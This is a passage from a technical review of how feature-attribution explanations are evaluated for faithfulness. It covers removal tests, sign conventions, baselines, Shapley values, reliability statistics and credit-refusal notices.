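Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to beat SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad to beat plain gradients. ROAR contradicts this order and their own tests reproduce it, which they count against ROAR and in favour of their tests. But if a test is judged valid because it agrees with theory, its results cannot also be evidence for that theory. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), by contrast, noted that integrated gradients satisfies completeness and other axioms but still does badly under ROAR, and took this as a reason to run benchmarks instead of trusting axioms.

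The reasoning is only partly circular, because the stroke that survives in the 7s is a fault in ROAR whichever method one favours. The new tests can also give unwelcome results, as when integrated gradients did badly on the transformer. But Cai and colleagues blamed the method for that result, whereas they blamed the test when integrated gradients did badly under ROAR. Integrated gradients, which they expected to do best, also has an advantage because removed pixels are replaced with the baseline value it uses.

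Hooker and colleagues' dataset with 16 artificial features could not have exposed the problem, because they ranked those features by their known true importance and used no negative scores. A similar dataset with features that count for one class and against another would show directly whether each test ranks a correct signed attribution above a wrong one.

### Optimising the removal score directly

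Even with perfect replacements, a removal test would be open to another objection, because a method can optimize the score directly. Hase and colleagues tried this for text with a random search that draws sets of words, runs the sufficiency test on each, and keeps the best set. With the same computing budget, it beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. A local search that improves each set step by step did even better.

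Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, did the same for images with a method called Ra-NEM. They trained a second network to produce heatmaps, with the insertion and deletion curves as its objective. Computing a whole curve at every training step would be too slow, but the area under an insertion curve is an average over the number of visible pixels:

$$\text{Insertion}\approx\mathbb{E}_k\big[s(x_{\text{top }k})\big],\qquad k \text{ drawn uniformly from } 1,\dots,d$$

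Here $x_{\text{top }k}$ is the image with only its $k$ highest-ranked pixels intact. Training can therefore draw a few random values of $k$ for each image and adjust the heatmap so that the class probability is high at those values. Ra-NEM's insertion area minus deletion area averaged 0.494 over four image classifiers, compared with 0.455 for the next best method and 0.374 for integrated gradients. Ra-NEM ranked first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG16, an older network. Møller and colleagues think it ranked lower there because it predicts a heatmap in one step, without checking the prediction against the classifier's output.

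Cai and colleagues object to this kind of optimisation, arguing that an explanation should reflect the model's behaviour, not find the deletions that change the output most. The objection is weak if a heatmap is meant only to show which pixels to remove first to lower the score fastest, because the best-scoring heatmap shows this most accurately. But optimisation becomes a problem when the best deletions exploit the model's odd responses to damaged inputs. Hase and colleagues found signs of this on SNLI, where the sufficiency score of random search was 16.9 points worse for models trained on incomplete texts than for ordinary ones. They are comfortable optimising the score only for models trained on incomplete texts.

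Møller and colleagues defend using the curves as a training target by pointing out that Ra-NEM also does well on other checks. It needs to remove only 16.8% of an image to change ResNet-50's prediction, against 24.2% for RISE, and it stays ahead whether the removed pixels become black, blurred or noisy. But the first check is another removal test, and Ra-NEM was trained with all three replacements. There is better evidence from scrambling the classifier's weights. The new heatmaps had a correlation of only 0.051 with the old ones, so the heatmaps depend on the classifier and are not just outlines of objects. A replacement not used in training would be a fairer test of whether the rankings hold beyond the score they were built to maximise. Even then, as Møller and colleagues note, Ra-NEM's scores only rank pixels, so they do not measure how much the output would change if a pixel were removed.

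## The view that faithfulness has no single correct measure

A heatmap that only ranks pixels would do badly on a test like infidelity, which checks whether the scores predict the size of each change in output. It would be odd to call the heatmap unfaithful for this if its makers never claimed that the scores predict those sizes. Shanklin and colleagues argue more generally that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and that nobody can judge accuracy without knowing what the explanation claims. An attribution leaves this unclear because its scores may be predictions, a ranking or a way of selecting features. Even a selected set of words may mean either that the prediction depends on those words or that they are enough to produce it.

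On this view, no measure of faithfulness is correct in general, but once someone has specified the claim, there is a definite answer to whether the explanation is faithful.

### Comparisons, assessments and pooling

To show where existing measures differ, Shanklin and colleagues write them all in one form:

$$\text{Faith}(e)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, and $\nu$ determines which altered inputs the evaluator compares with the original. The assessment $\ell$ turns the model's scores in each comparison into a mark for the explanation. The pooling rule $\mathcal{A}$ combines the marks into one number, usually by averaging.

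Comprehensiveness removes one set of top-ranked words and measures how much the model's score falls. AOPC measures the same fall for sets of many sizes and averages the results. Infidelity uses random perturbations and measures the squared error, negated so that higher is better.

They rewrite eight measures in this way, and each new version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The eight fall into three families:

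| Family | What should hold | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The scores predict or track changes in the output | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the identified features moves the output | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, prediction gap on important features |
| Retained support and invariance | The identified features keep the score high, or disturbing the others leaves it unchanged | Sufficiency, insertion, prediction gap on unimportant features |

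The two prediction gaps come from the OpenXAI benchmark. Both measure the average absolute change in output after adding random noise, one to the top-ranked features and the other to all the remaining features. ROAR does not fit the scheme because it retrains the model instead of only changing the input.

### Three attributions of a four-feature model

Two measures are rank-non-equivalent if there is some model and input for which they put the same two explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove this for infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness with one small example. A model with four features gives a score of 20 when all are present. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1. With only two features left, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. Here are three attributions,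 with sufficiency and comprehensiveness applied to the top two features of each:

| Attribution | Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| E | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| F | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution scores best on one measure. D matches the four removal effects exactly, so its infidelity is zero, but its top two features contribute almost nothing by themselves. F scores best on comprehensiveness because features 3 and 4 can substitute for each other. Removing one of them lowers the output by at most 2 points, while removing both lowers it by 19.

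Better measurement could not remove this conflict, because the model has a defined score for every combination of features and the evaluator computes each measure exactly, without sampling. Differences in sign do not cause it either, since all the removal effects and scores are positive. The example does not show how often such conflicts arise in trained networks.

### Where the sign enters

Measures can also conflict because they treat the direction of a prediction change differently. Suppose an evaluator applies comprehensiveness and the prediction gap on important features to the top word of the example review, removing the word in both cases instead of adding noise. Attribution A ranks "good" first and gets a prediction gap of 0.36 but a comprehensiveness of −0.36. Attribution C ranks "horrible" first and gets 0.28 on both. A therefore scores higher on the prediction gap, and C scores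 higher on comprehensiveness. The two measures use the same comparisons and pooling here, and differ only in the assessment, where the prediction gap takes the absolute value of the change.

Infidelity tests the sign, because a score with the wrong sign differs from the actual change by more than the size of that change. But it combines sign errors with errors of size, so a wrong sign on a weak feature raises the measure only slightly. Faithfulness correlation also starts from signed changes, but it combines them in a way that measures only how features compare with one another.

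Liu and colleagues' violation test is not one of the eight, but it also fits the scheme, with a mismatch of signs as its assessment. On this view, the dispute over polarity is partly about what attributions are meant to show, and testing the sign requires a reason to think they are meant to show the direction of a feature's effect.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American credit notices provide such a reason. Under the official interpretation of the rules, the reasons a lender gives must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure developed by researchers at Wells Fargo. It groups related inputs, such as several measures of credit history, into factors. It then uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and an approved reference profile's score among these factors. The score is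 the log-odds of default, so a positive contribution counts against the applicant. The notice lists a fixed number of factors with the largest contributions.

An unsigned ranking would be useless here. Suppose long employment lowered an applicant's log-odds by 5 and missed payments raised them by 3. The ranking would put employment first, but a notice that gave it as the main reason for refusal would be false. It would also defeat the law's purposes, which are to discourage discrimination by making lenders state their grounds and to help applicants correct errors or improve their records.

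Ranking by signed contribution avoids that mistake but can still lead to a smaller one. Shanklin and colleagues prove that naming the factors with the largest contributions amounts to maximising a variant of faithfulness correlation. This measure compares factors only with one another, so if a notice has room for four reasons and only three factors counted against the applicant, the highest-scoring notice still includes a fourth factor that did not. A lender would need to check separately that every named contribution is above zero.

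The setting also affects which reference profile is suitable. In a notice, the lender explains why it refused an application instead of approving it, which favours a reference close to the approval threshold. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its worked example uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each input.

Interactions between factors are harder to handle. Suppose a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the interacting factors alone would lower the log-odds by 4, and the notice would not prompt an applicant whose credit use was misreported to check it. Ranking factors by the effect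 of correcting each one alone can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one changes nothing, so the ranking gives both factors zero effect.

So the framework does not determine which measure the lender should use. Here the law makes the direction clear and narrows the choice of reference, but reasonable people could still disagree about how to rank the factors.

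### Disagreement as measurement error

Many researchers see conflicting measures as a fault to repair. Shanklin and colleagues reply that their versions reproduce each original exactly, so the measures define different quantities and are not noisy readings of one. But different quantities can still indicate the same property, as the height of a mercury column and the resistance of a wire both indicate temperature. Comprehensiveness and infidelity could likewise be imperfect indicators of one property. The better argument is the earlier one, that there is no such property until someone specifies what the attribution means. Even then, Shanklin and colleagues allow that some choices, such as the replacement value, may be matters of measurement.

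Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed reliability tests from psychology. They used one network trained on CIFAR-10, four attribution methods and an edge detector that ignores the model, and checked whether a measure ranks the methods alike from image to image. Their statistic was Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value that Tomsett and colleagues found for AOPC or the faithfulness estimate was 0.48. Without the edge detector, the highest was 0.37.

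A low alpha is ambiguous, because a method may really explain some images better than others, and a measure that correctly reflected this would look unreliable. It is harder to justify a ranking of methods that changes with the replacement value. Input times gradient had the best AOPC when pixels were replaced with the average colour, but SHAP had the best when they were replaced with random colours.

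In the same study, the two signed methods did worse than a random order when the evaluator removed the lowest-scoring pixels first. The network was more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, and removing opposing pixels could hardly raise a probability that high. On the 1,600 images with confidence of at most 80%, the signed methods beat the random order. An evaluator could easily mistake the effect of high confidence for a fault in the negative scores.

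Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tried to settle the matter with models whose reasoning is visible. They trained decision trees to predict a number computed from the shapes in artificial images. A tree checks one pixel after another, so they scored the pixels it had checked for a given image and treated the result as a perfect explanation. They then applied four measures to 2,000 images from each of two datasets:

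| Measure | Value they expected | Black backgrounds | Textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| AOPC | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

They concluded that none of the measures is reliable enough for real use. But their explanation is perfect only as a list of the pixels that the tree checked. The size of each score came from impurity, a measure of how well a split sorts the training data, and not from the pixel's effect on this prediction, so there is no reason for the scores to have zero infidelity. AOPC also has no natural maximum of 1, because it depends on how far the output can fall. The drop in faithfulness correlation from 0.79 to 0.30 is better evidence of measurement error, because the datasets differed only in their backgrounds and the kind of explanation stayed the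 same, although each dataset had its own tree.

### Larger comparisons of measures

In 2024, Klein, Lüth and colleagues published *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, which introduced LATEC, a benchmark of 17 attribution methods and 20 measures that covers 7,560 combinations across photographs, medical volumes and 3D point clouds. Eleven of the measures concern faithfulness, and the rest concern robustness and simplicity. For each method, they tested whether the measures of one property agreed on the method's rank better than random ranks would. For four methods, including input times gradient and DeepLIFT, the measures did so in only about 27% of cases on images.

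One attention-based method ranked first of 17 on three faithfulness measures, including ROAD, and last on sufficiency. The measures agreed much more closely on KernelSHAP, mostly because it did consistently badly on images.

Klein and colleagues recommend using many measures, ranking the methods on each one, and reporting the average rank and its spread. Sarpong and Commey also advise reporting several measures and where they disagree. Doing so protects against picking only the measure that favors a particular method. But if the measures test different claims, the average rank doesn't show how well a method does on any one of them, so a good average is of little use to a lender who needs reasons for refusing a loan.

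Newer studies contain both kinds of disagreement. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested heatmaps for a classifier of breast MRI scans. When they replaced image patches with black, every method had a deletion area between 0.346 and 0.358, and a random order had 0.355. When they instead blocked attention to the patches, the random order's area rose to 0.512, and the two best methods had 0.336. Both tests had the same aim, so replacing patches with black was a poor way to measure faithfulness.

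In the same study, Grad-CAM, which uses a class's gradients to weight the network's internal features, was one of the two best methods. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged its heatmaps over all three diagnoses, using absolute gradients, its deletion area worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. This happened because the averaged heatmap shows what matters to the diagnoses in general, while the deletion test measures confidence in one of them.

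Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026), in *DocXEval*, used 17 measures to compare 13 methods on models that read scanned documents. They found moderate to strong agreement among several faithfulness measures, so these measures do not always conflict. They classed infidelity as unreliable, but they used a version that replaces the whole input with noise, which *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* describes as a robust form of completeness. This version mainly tests whether the attribution scores add up to the total change in output, so there is little reason to expect it to agree with tests of which features matter.

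### Telling the two explanations apart

The two readings differ on what should happen when measurement improves. If error is the main cause, conflicts between measures should shrink once removal is clean and the evaluator computes every comparison instead of a sample. Rong and colleagues' work on disguised pixels supports this: a better replacement for the removed pixels brought the results of two removal orders much closer together. If the measures test different claims, some conflicts should remain even with perfect removal, as they do in the four-feature example. Models trained on incomplete inputs would be a good place to check for these remaining conflicts.

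Knowing a model's mechanism does not always determine the right sign for an attribution. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses small handcrafted networks with known mechanisms, including some in which one feature cancels another. It gives the example of a patient whose normal temperature would suggest a low risk of death, except that the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. An attribution could describe the model correctly by scoring the temperature as −3 and the drug as +3, or by giving the temperature zero because removing it changes nothing while the drug is on record.

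Some failures are clearly defects in the measures, because the results would be wrong under any sensible choice of the claim being tested. For example, the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately absurd attribution that outscored leading methods on existing measures.

For ordinary methods, evaluators could check whether measures agree more within Shanklin and colleagues' three families than between them. They would have to allow for noise, because random error lowers the correlation between two measures even when both have the same target:

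$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{q_1 q_2}$$

Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, meaning how well each correlates with a repetition of itself. Tomsett and colleagues report that, for heatmaps of gradient size, AOPC had a correlation of 0.34 with the faithfulness estimate, while two versions of AOPC with different pixel replacements had a correlation of 0.62 with each other. If 0.62 is taken as the reliability of AOPC, the two measures could have the same target only if the faithfulness estimate had a reliability of about 0.19, which would make it mostly noise. That is possible, since they computed it from 100 of each image's 1,024 pixels. For SHAP, the correlation between AOPC and the estimate was 0.00, which is hard to reconcile with a shared target unless the estimate contained almost no information.

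## What a positive or negative score is relative to

A feature's score is positive if the output is higher with the feature than without it, and negative if the output is lower. The sign therefore depends on which output the attribution explains, which other features are present, and what replaces the feature when it is removed. If an attribution and the removal effect used to check it differ in any of these respects, they can have opposite signs and both be correct. The violation test, which compares the two signs for the top-scoring feature, would still count this as an error.

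### Logits, probabilities and margins

Suppose an image classifier chooses between "dog", "wolf" and "horse", and a photograph contains a patch of thick grey fur. Without the patch, the three logits are 3, 1 and 0. The patch adds 0.5 to the logit for "dog" and 1.5 to the logit for "wolf", and doesn't affect "horse". The classifier predicts "dog" either way, but the effect of the patch depends on the output:

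| Output | Without the patch | With the patch | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit for "dog" | 3 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| Probability of "dog" | 0.844 | 0.715 | −0.129 |
| Logit for "dog" minus logit for "wolf" | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Logit for "dog" minus logit for "horse" | 3 | 3.5 | +0.5 |

An attribution of the logit correctly gives the patch a positive score, but an evaluator who checks that score against the probability will count it as a polarity violation.

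Cai and colleagues call such a feature a weak positive contributor. Write $\delta_k$ for the amount the feature adds to the logit of class $k$, and $p_k$ for the probability of class $k$ without the feature. The feature is a weak positive contributor to class $y$ if

$$1<e^{\delta_y}<\sum_{k\neq y}\frac{p_k}{1-p_y}\,e^{\delta_k}$$

The left inequality means the feature raises the logit of class $y$. The right one means it raises the rival classes by more on average, with more likely rivals weighted more heavily. In the example, $e^{0.5}$ is 1.65. "Wolf" has 73% of the rivals' probability and "horse" has 27%, so the average on the right is $0.73\times 4.48+0.27\times 1$, or about 3.55.

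The proof that such a feature lowers the probability of its class takes two steps. Adding the feature multiplies each class's term in the softmax by $e^{\delta_k}$, so the new probability is

$$p_y^{\text{new}}=\frac{p_y\,e^{\delta_y}}{\sum_k p_k\,e^{\delta_k}}$$

This is smaller than $p_y$ exactly when $e^{\delta_y}$ is smaller than the denominator, which is an average of $e^{\delta_k}$ over all classes. Class $y$ itself contributes $p_y e^{\delta_y}$ to that average. Subtracting this term from both sides and dividing by $1-p_y$ gives the right-hand inequality of the definition. The reverse can also happen, as when a feature lowers the logit for "dog" by 0.5 but raises its probability because it lowers the logit for "wolf" by 1.5.

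*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* uses this result to defend heatmaps that give negative scores to parts of the object the classifier recognised. Such scores need not be mistakes if the heatmap explains a probability. But the proof assumes that the feature can be removed perfectly, and it defines "attribution" as the effect of removing that feature from the full input. A Shapley value or an integrated-gradients score for the same probability could still be positive.

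Gradients have the same problem. *ECSEL* (2026), a paper on classifiers built from explicit equations, derives the rule for small changes. If $G_c$ is the rate at which a feature raises the logit of class $c$, the probability of that class changes at the rate

$$p_c\Big(G_c-\sum_r p_r\,G_r\Big)$$

A feature raises the probability of class $c$ only if it helps class $c$ more than it helps the average class. Liu and colleagues measured violations using the model's confidence, but their formulas for the gradient-based methods don't specify whether the gradient is of a logit or a probability. If it was of a logit and the confidence came from a softmax, some of the features they counted as violations could be weak positive contributors to the logit.

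There is a good argument against explaining a single logit. Suppose a programmer changes the classifier so that it subtracts 1 from all three logits whenever the fur is present. The softmax ignores a shift common to all classes, so every probability stays the same on every input, but the fur patch now changes the logit for "dog" by −0.5 instead of +0.5. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows more generally that adding any one function of the input to all the logits can change their gradients arbitrarily without affecting the predictions. It concludes that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". That goes too far for someone studying the logits that one particular network actually computes, but it seems right for someone who wants to know why the network predicted "dog".

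The difference between two logits avoids the problem, because adding the same amount to both cancels out. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) attributes this difference to visual concepts, and uses integrated gradients so that the scores can be negative. The user has to name a rival class, though, and that choice can change a score's sign. For example, the fur counts against "dog" if the rival is "wolf" but in favour of it if the rival is "horse".

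Two outputs that always rise and fall together can still lead to different attributions. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, ran integrated gradients on a language model's answers to 120 questions and explained each generated token's logit, log-probability and probability. The rankings of the prompt tokens correlated at only 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. The last correlation is the lowest, although removing a token changes the probability and its logarithm in the same direction because a logarithm preserves order. The rankings can still differ because integrated gradients adds up many small changes along a path, and the logarithm gives more weight to changes that happen while the probability is low.

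Nguyen compared rankings, but signs can change for the same reason. Suppose a class has a probability of 0.1 with neither "cheap" nor "nasty", 0.3 with "cheap" alone, 0.9 with "nasty" alone and 0.6 with both. Adding "cheap" before "nasty" raises the probability by 0.2, and adding it after "nasty" lowers the probability by 0.3, so its Shapley value is −0.05. On the log-probability scale, the same two changes are +1.10 and −0.41, so its Shapley value is +0.35.

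### Average contributions and single removals

*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) explains that the effect of adding a feature to a nonlinear model depends on which features are already present. Shapley values average this effect over all possible sets of other features. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes single removals as averages that put all their weight on the effect when every other feature is present. That effect has a weight of only $1/d$ in the Shapley value of a feature among $d$ features, or 1% for a review of 100 words. The removal effect can therefore be negative while the other 99% of the average is positive.

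Two features are enough for this to happen. Let a model score 0 with neither feature, 1 with either alone and 0.8 with both. The features could be two compliments that sound slightly sarcastic together. Whichever arrives first adds 1, and whichever arrives second takes away 0.2, so each has a Shapley value of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1)+\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8-1)=+0.4$$

But removing either feature from the full input raises the score from 0.8 to 1, a removal effect of −0.2, so even exact Shapley values, which have no sampling error, fail the violation test.

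No other method that satisfies completeness could pass. Its two scores must sum to 0.8, so the one with the larger absolute value must be positive, but both removal effects are negative. Input times gradient does not satisfy completeness and can pass. For the model $x_1+x_2-1.2\,x_1x_2$, which gives the outputs above when each feature is 0 or 1, it gives each feature a score of −0.2. These scores sum to −0.4, although the model's output is 0.8 higher with both features than with neither.

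The sign also depends on what counts as one feature. If the evaluator treats the two compliments as a single phrase and removes them together, the score falls by 0.8, so the phrase has a positive effect even though each of its parts has a negative one. The sign can also differ when one evaluator removes words and another removes sentences, or when evaluators remove image patches of different sizes.

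Changing the score that the model gives to both features together produces several familiar cases:

| Score with both features | Shapley value of each | Removal effect of each | Violation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | passes |
| 0.8 | +0.4 | −0.2 | fails |
| 0.99 | +0.495 | −0.01 | fails |
| 1 | +0.5 | 0 | passes |
| 1.5 | +0.75 | +0.5 | passes |

With a score of 1, the features are redundant, and the attribution passes only because removing either feature alone has no effect. If the score is 0.99 instead, the Shapley values hardly change, but the attribution fails. *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (2021) uses cases like the first to argue that removing one feature at a time reveals little about importance.

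The top row matches Cai and colleagues' cancellation example, $(x_1-x_2)^2$ at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$. Integrated gradients gives both features a score of zero there, although removing either one changes the output by 1. These scores also pass the violation test, because zero has no sign to compare with the sign of the effect. The test therefore accepts scores that miss two effects of size 1 but rejects scores that disagree in sign with two effects of size 0.2.

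Another path would give the features opposite signs. If $x_1$ goes from 0 to 1 before $x_2$ does, the output first rises by 1 and then falls by 1, so $x_1$ gets +1 and $x_2$ gets −1. Reversing the order swaps the scores. Averaging the scores from the two orders gives each feature 0, the same as the straight path.

Whether the removal effect or the Shapley value has the right sign depends on what the user wants to know. An editor who wonders whether cutting one compliment would make the review sound more positive needs the removal effect, and a Shapley value of +0.4 would be misleading. Someone who wants to divide the credit for the review's total score needs scores that add up to that total, and the removal effects don't. *Explaining by Removing* likewise says that whether such scores are preferable may depend on the use.

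### Changing the replacement value

The replacement value can change the sign of a feature's score even in a linear model with one feature. Suppose the log-odds that an applicant will repay a loan rise by 0.5 for every $10,000 of income, and the applicant earns $60,000. The applicant's income contributes +3 to the log-odds if the replacement value is zero, but −1 if it is $80,000.

Changing the attribution method does not remove this dependence on the reference value. For a model that uses a single feature, Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that any attribution must give that feature $s(x)-s(x')$ if it satisfies completeness and gives zero to features that never affect the output. The removal effect is also $s(x)-s(x')$ if the evaluator uses the same replacement value. Suppose more income always raises the model's score. If the attribution uses zero as the reference income and the evaluator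 uses $80,000, every applicant who earns less than $80,000 counts as a violation.

Zero income is a strange baseline for most applicants, but there may be no better one that suits everybody. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attribution. SHAP software usually averages over a set of background examples instead of using one baseline. The result still depends on that set, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that a different set changes the quantity the software estimates.

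Whether a word counts for or against a negative prediction depends on what replaces it. "Good" counts against one if the replacement is a mask token, but would probably count in favour if the replacement were "superb". Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, gives a less obvious example, the review "plot is fun but confusing", which a classifier labelled negative. To estimate the contribution of "plot", a Shapley method fills the positions of missing words with substitutes that fit the context. The classifier's score for the negative class was 0.03 for "plot is fun but brief" and 0.51 for "practice is fun but brief", so "plot" lowers that score by 0.48 compared with "practice". Lu regards "plot" as the second most important reason for the negative prediction, after "confusing", and attributes the contrary result to the substitute.

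Lu's remedy is to favour replacement words that give the classifier no information about the class. This would at least prevent the evaluator from replacing one word that strongly favours a class with another. But, as Lu acknowledges, a word that is uninformative by itself may still have an effect in combination with other words. Lu's view that "plot" supports the verdict comes from testing rankings that language researchers proposed, so it isn't an independent fact about the classifier.

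Sarpong and Commey take the opposite view, that dependence on the baseline is correct. They call it a failure only when researchers don't state their baseline, or present the resulting attribution as the only correct one. This is more convincing for income than for "plot". A lender can have a good reason to compare an applicant with someone who earns $80,000, but nobody has a reason to ask what "plot" contributes compared with "practice". For words, the replacement is usually meant only to represent the word's absence, so a sign that changes with the replacement suggests that the method has not found a way to represent absence.

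Liu and colleagues' results may contain such cases. If their violation levels are averages over the three ways of removing a feature, then for any input with an intermediate level, the top feature's effect changed direction or vanished depending on how they removed it.

### The sign of income across loan applicants

A feature can also have a positive score on one input and a negative score on the next. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, measured how often this happens in a model that predicts loan defaults. The model combines four tree-based learners with a neural network and uses a public dataset of 32,581 applications. Pratama and Tseng calculated SHAP values for 100 applicants, with 200 training examples as the background, and recorded the share of applicants for whom each feature had its more common sign:

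| Feature | Share with the more common sign |
|---|---|
| Loan as a share of income | 0.79 |
| Loan for a business venture | 0.79 |
| Loan grade | 0.76 |
| Renting a home | 0.63 |
| Loan amount | 0.59 |
| Income | 0.53 |

The share can't be lower than 0.5, and 100 flips of a fair coin would give 0.54 on average. Income is therefore as close to a coin flip as a feature can be. The model's output was also more sensitive to income than to any other feature, so income's low share does not mean that it had no effect.

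Pratama and Tseng attribute "some of this" to a legitimate interaction that a good model should capture, in which income raises the predicted risk when the loan is large and lowers it otherwise. They don't estimate how much of the variation it explains. They treat the rest as a weakness in the attributions, and recommend that anyone who reports attributions also report how stable the signs are.

A simpler explanation, which they do not consider, is that each SHAP value is relative to the background examples, so a feature's sign should change from person to person even if the feature has the same effect on everyone. For example, five applicants in the linear repayment model might earn $40,000, $60,000, $75,000, $90,000 and $135,000, an average of $80,000. With that average as the reference, three have a negative score for income and two have a positive one, so the share is 0.6. Yet an extra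 $10,000 would help all five by the same amount. A share near 0.5 may only mean that about half of the applicants earn more than the level at which the score changes sign.

The dataset includes income, loan amount and the ratio between them as separate features. When SHAP replaces an applicant's income but keeps the ratio, it creates a combination that no real applicant could have. SHAP then attributes part of income's effect to the ratio, and the sign of income's remaining score is hard to interpret.

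More tests could separate these causes. If the sign of the income score changes at the same income level for every applicant, the cause is the reference. If it changes at different levels depending on the size of the loan, the model has learned an interaction between income and loan size. If it changes when the software explains the same applicant again with a different random seed, the cause is sampling error.

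The audit also shows what can go wrong when an explanation leaves out the reference. Pratama and Tseng had a small language model explain one applicant's scores in plain English. The applicant earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000, and the predicted probability of default was 0.94. Income had a score of −0.057, meaning that it lowered the risk, but the language model wrote that income was one of the reasons for the high risk. This was an error, since its task was to restate the scores. However, the claim would make sense if the applicant were compared with someone whose income is several times the loan, even though the same income may well lower the risk relative to the general population.

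For the same reason, an average over many inputs is a poor guide to any one of them. Xie and Al-Moubayed summarise each feature by its average signed SHAP value over 2,000 examples, and report the share of examples with the majority sign to check how representative that average is. With a share of 0.53, comparing the sign of the average with the effect of removing the feature for one applicant would be nearly meaningless.

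### Conditions for counting a wrong sign

Sarpong and Commey propose a procedure for deciding whether two attribution methods really disagree, which works equally well for comparing an attribution with a removal effect. Researchers first confirm that both use the same output and divide the input into the same features. They then compare the baselines and the way each represents absent features. Next, they estimate the approximation error by running each method with more computation. They report the disagreement as real only if it remains after these checks. Xie and Al-Moubayed apply the first condition by making all the methods in a comparison explain the same number, such as the log-odds.

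Nguyen adds that the evaluator should change only the features that the attribution scores. This matters for language models because each word they generate becomes part of the input for the next. Nguyen ranked the prompt tokens in two ways, once with the generated words fixed and only the prompt scored, and once with generated words also able to receive scores. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63. Letting the model write a new answer after each removal is a different test, so Nguyen recommends scoring the original answer.

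These conditions are easy to meet for integrated gradients on a review. If the attribution explains the probability of "negative" relative to all-zero word vectors, the evaluator should replace the top word's vector with zeros, leave the other words unchanged and measure the probability of "negative" again. Deleting the word or measuring a logit instead would introduce a mismatch unrelated to the attribution's quality.

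Integrated gradients and Shapley values still differ from the test because they average over many situations and the test uses one. For Shapley values, an evaluator could remove this difference by measuring the feature's effect in many random subsets and averaging the results. But with the right weights that average is the Shapley value, so the test would only detect errors in estimating it. The evaluator therefore has to decide what the sign is supposed to predict. If users will take a positive score to mean that the probability would fall without the word, a single removal is the correct test, and the exact Shapley value of +0.4 should fail it. If the score is meant only as an average contribution, failing that test does not make it wrong.

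Any of these mismatches could contribute to the 42% violation rate that Liu and colleagues report for integrated gradients on transformers. Repeating their test with the method's own baseline as the only replacement value, and with the same model output for both the attribution and the test, would show how much of that rate comes from comparing different quantities.

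## Text classifiers

Text is already divided into words, so evaluators have an obvious unit to remove, and a word's tone suggests which way its effect should go. But removing a word can make a sentence ungrammatical, and a "not" can reverse the effect of the words after it.

### What to remove and what to leave in its place

Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To measure the effect of a whole word, an evaluator has to remove all its tokens together and add up their attribution scores. Tokens also complicate comparisons between two versions of a text. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, altered texts until a classifier changed its label, and compared the attributions before and after. The two versions often had different numbers of tokens, so the comparison required a form of Kendall's $\tau$ that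 accepts incomplete rankings.

Single words matter less in longer texts. *UNMASK* (2026) reports an average length of 19 tokens for SST-2, which contains sentences from film reviews, and 231 for IMDB, which contains full reviews. One token is about 5% of an average SST-2 sentence but less than 0.5% of an average IMDB review, so the effect of removing it is more likely to be lost in noise in IMDB.

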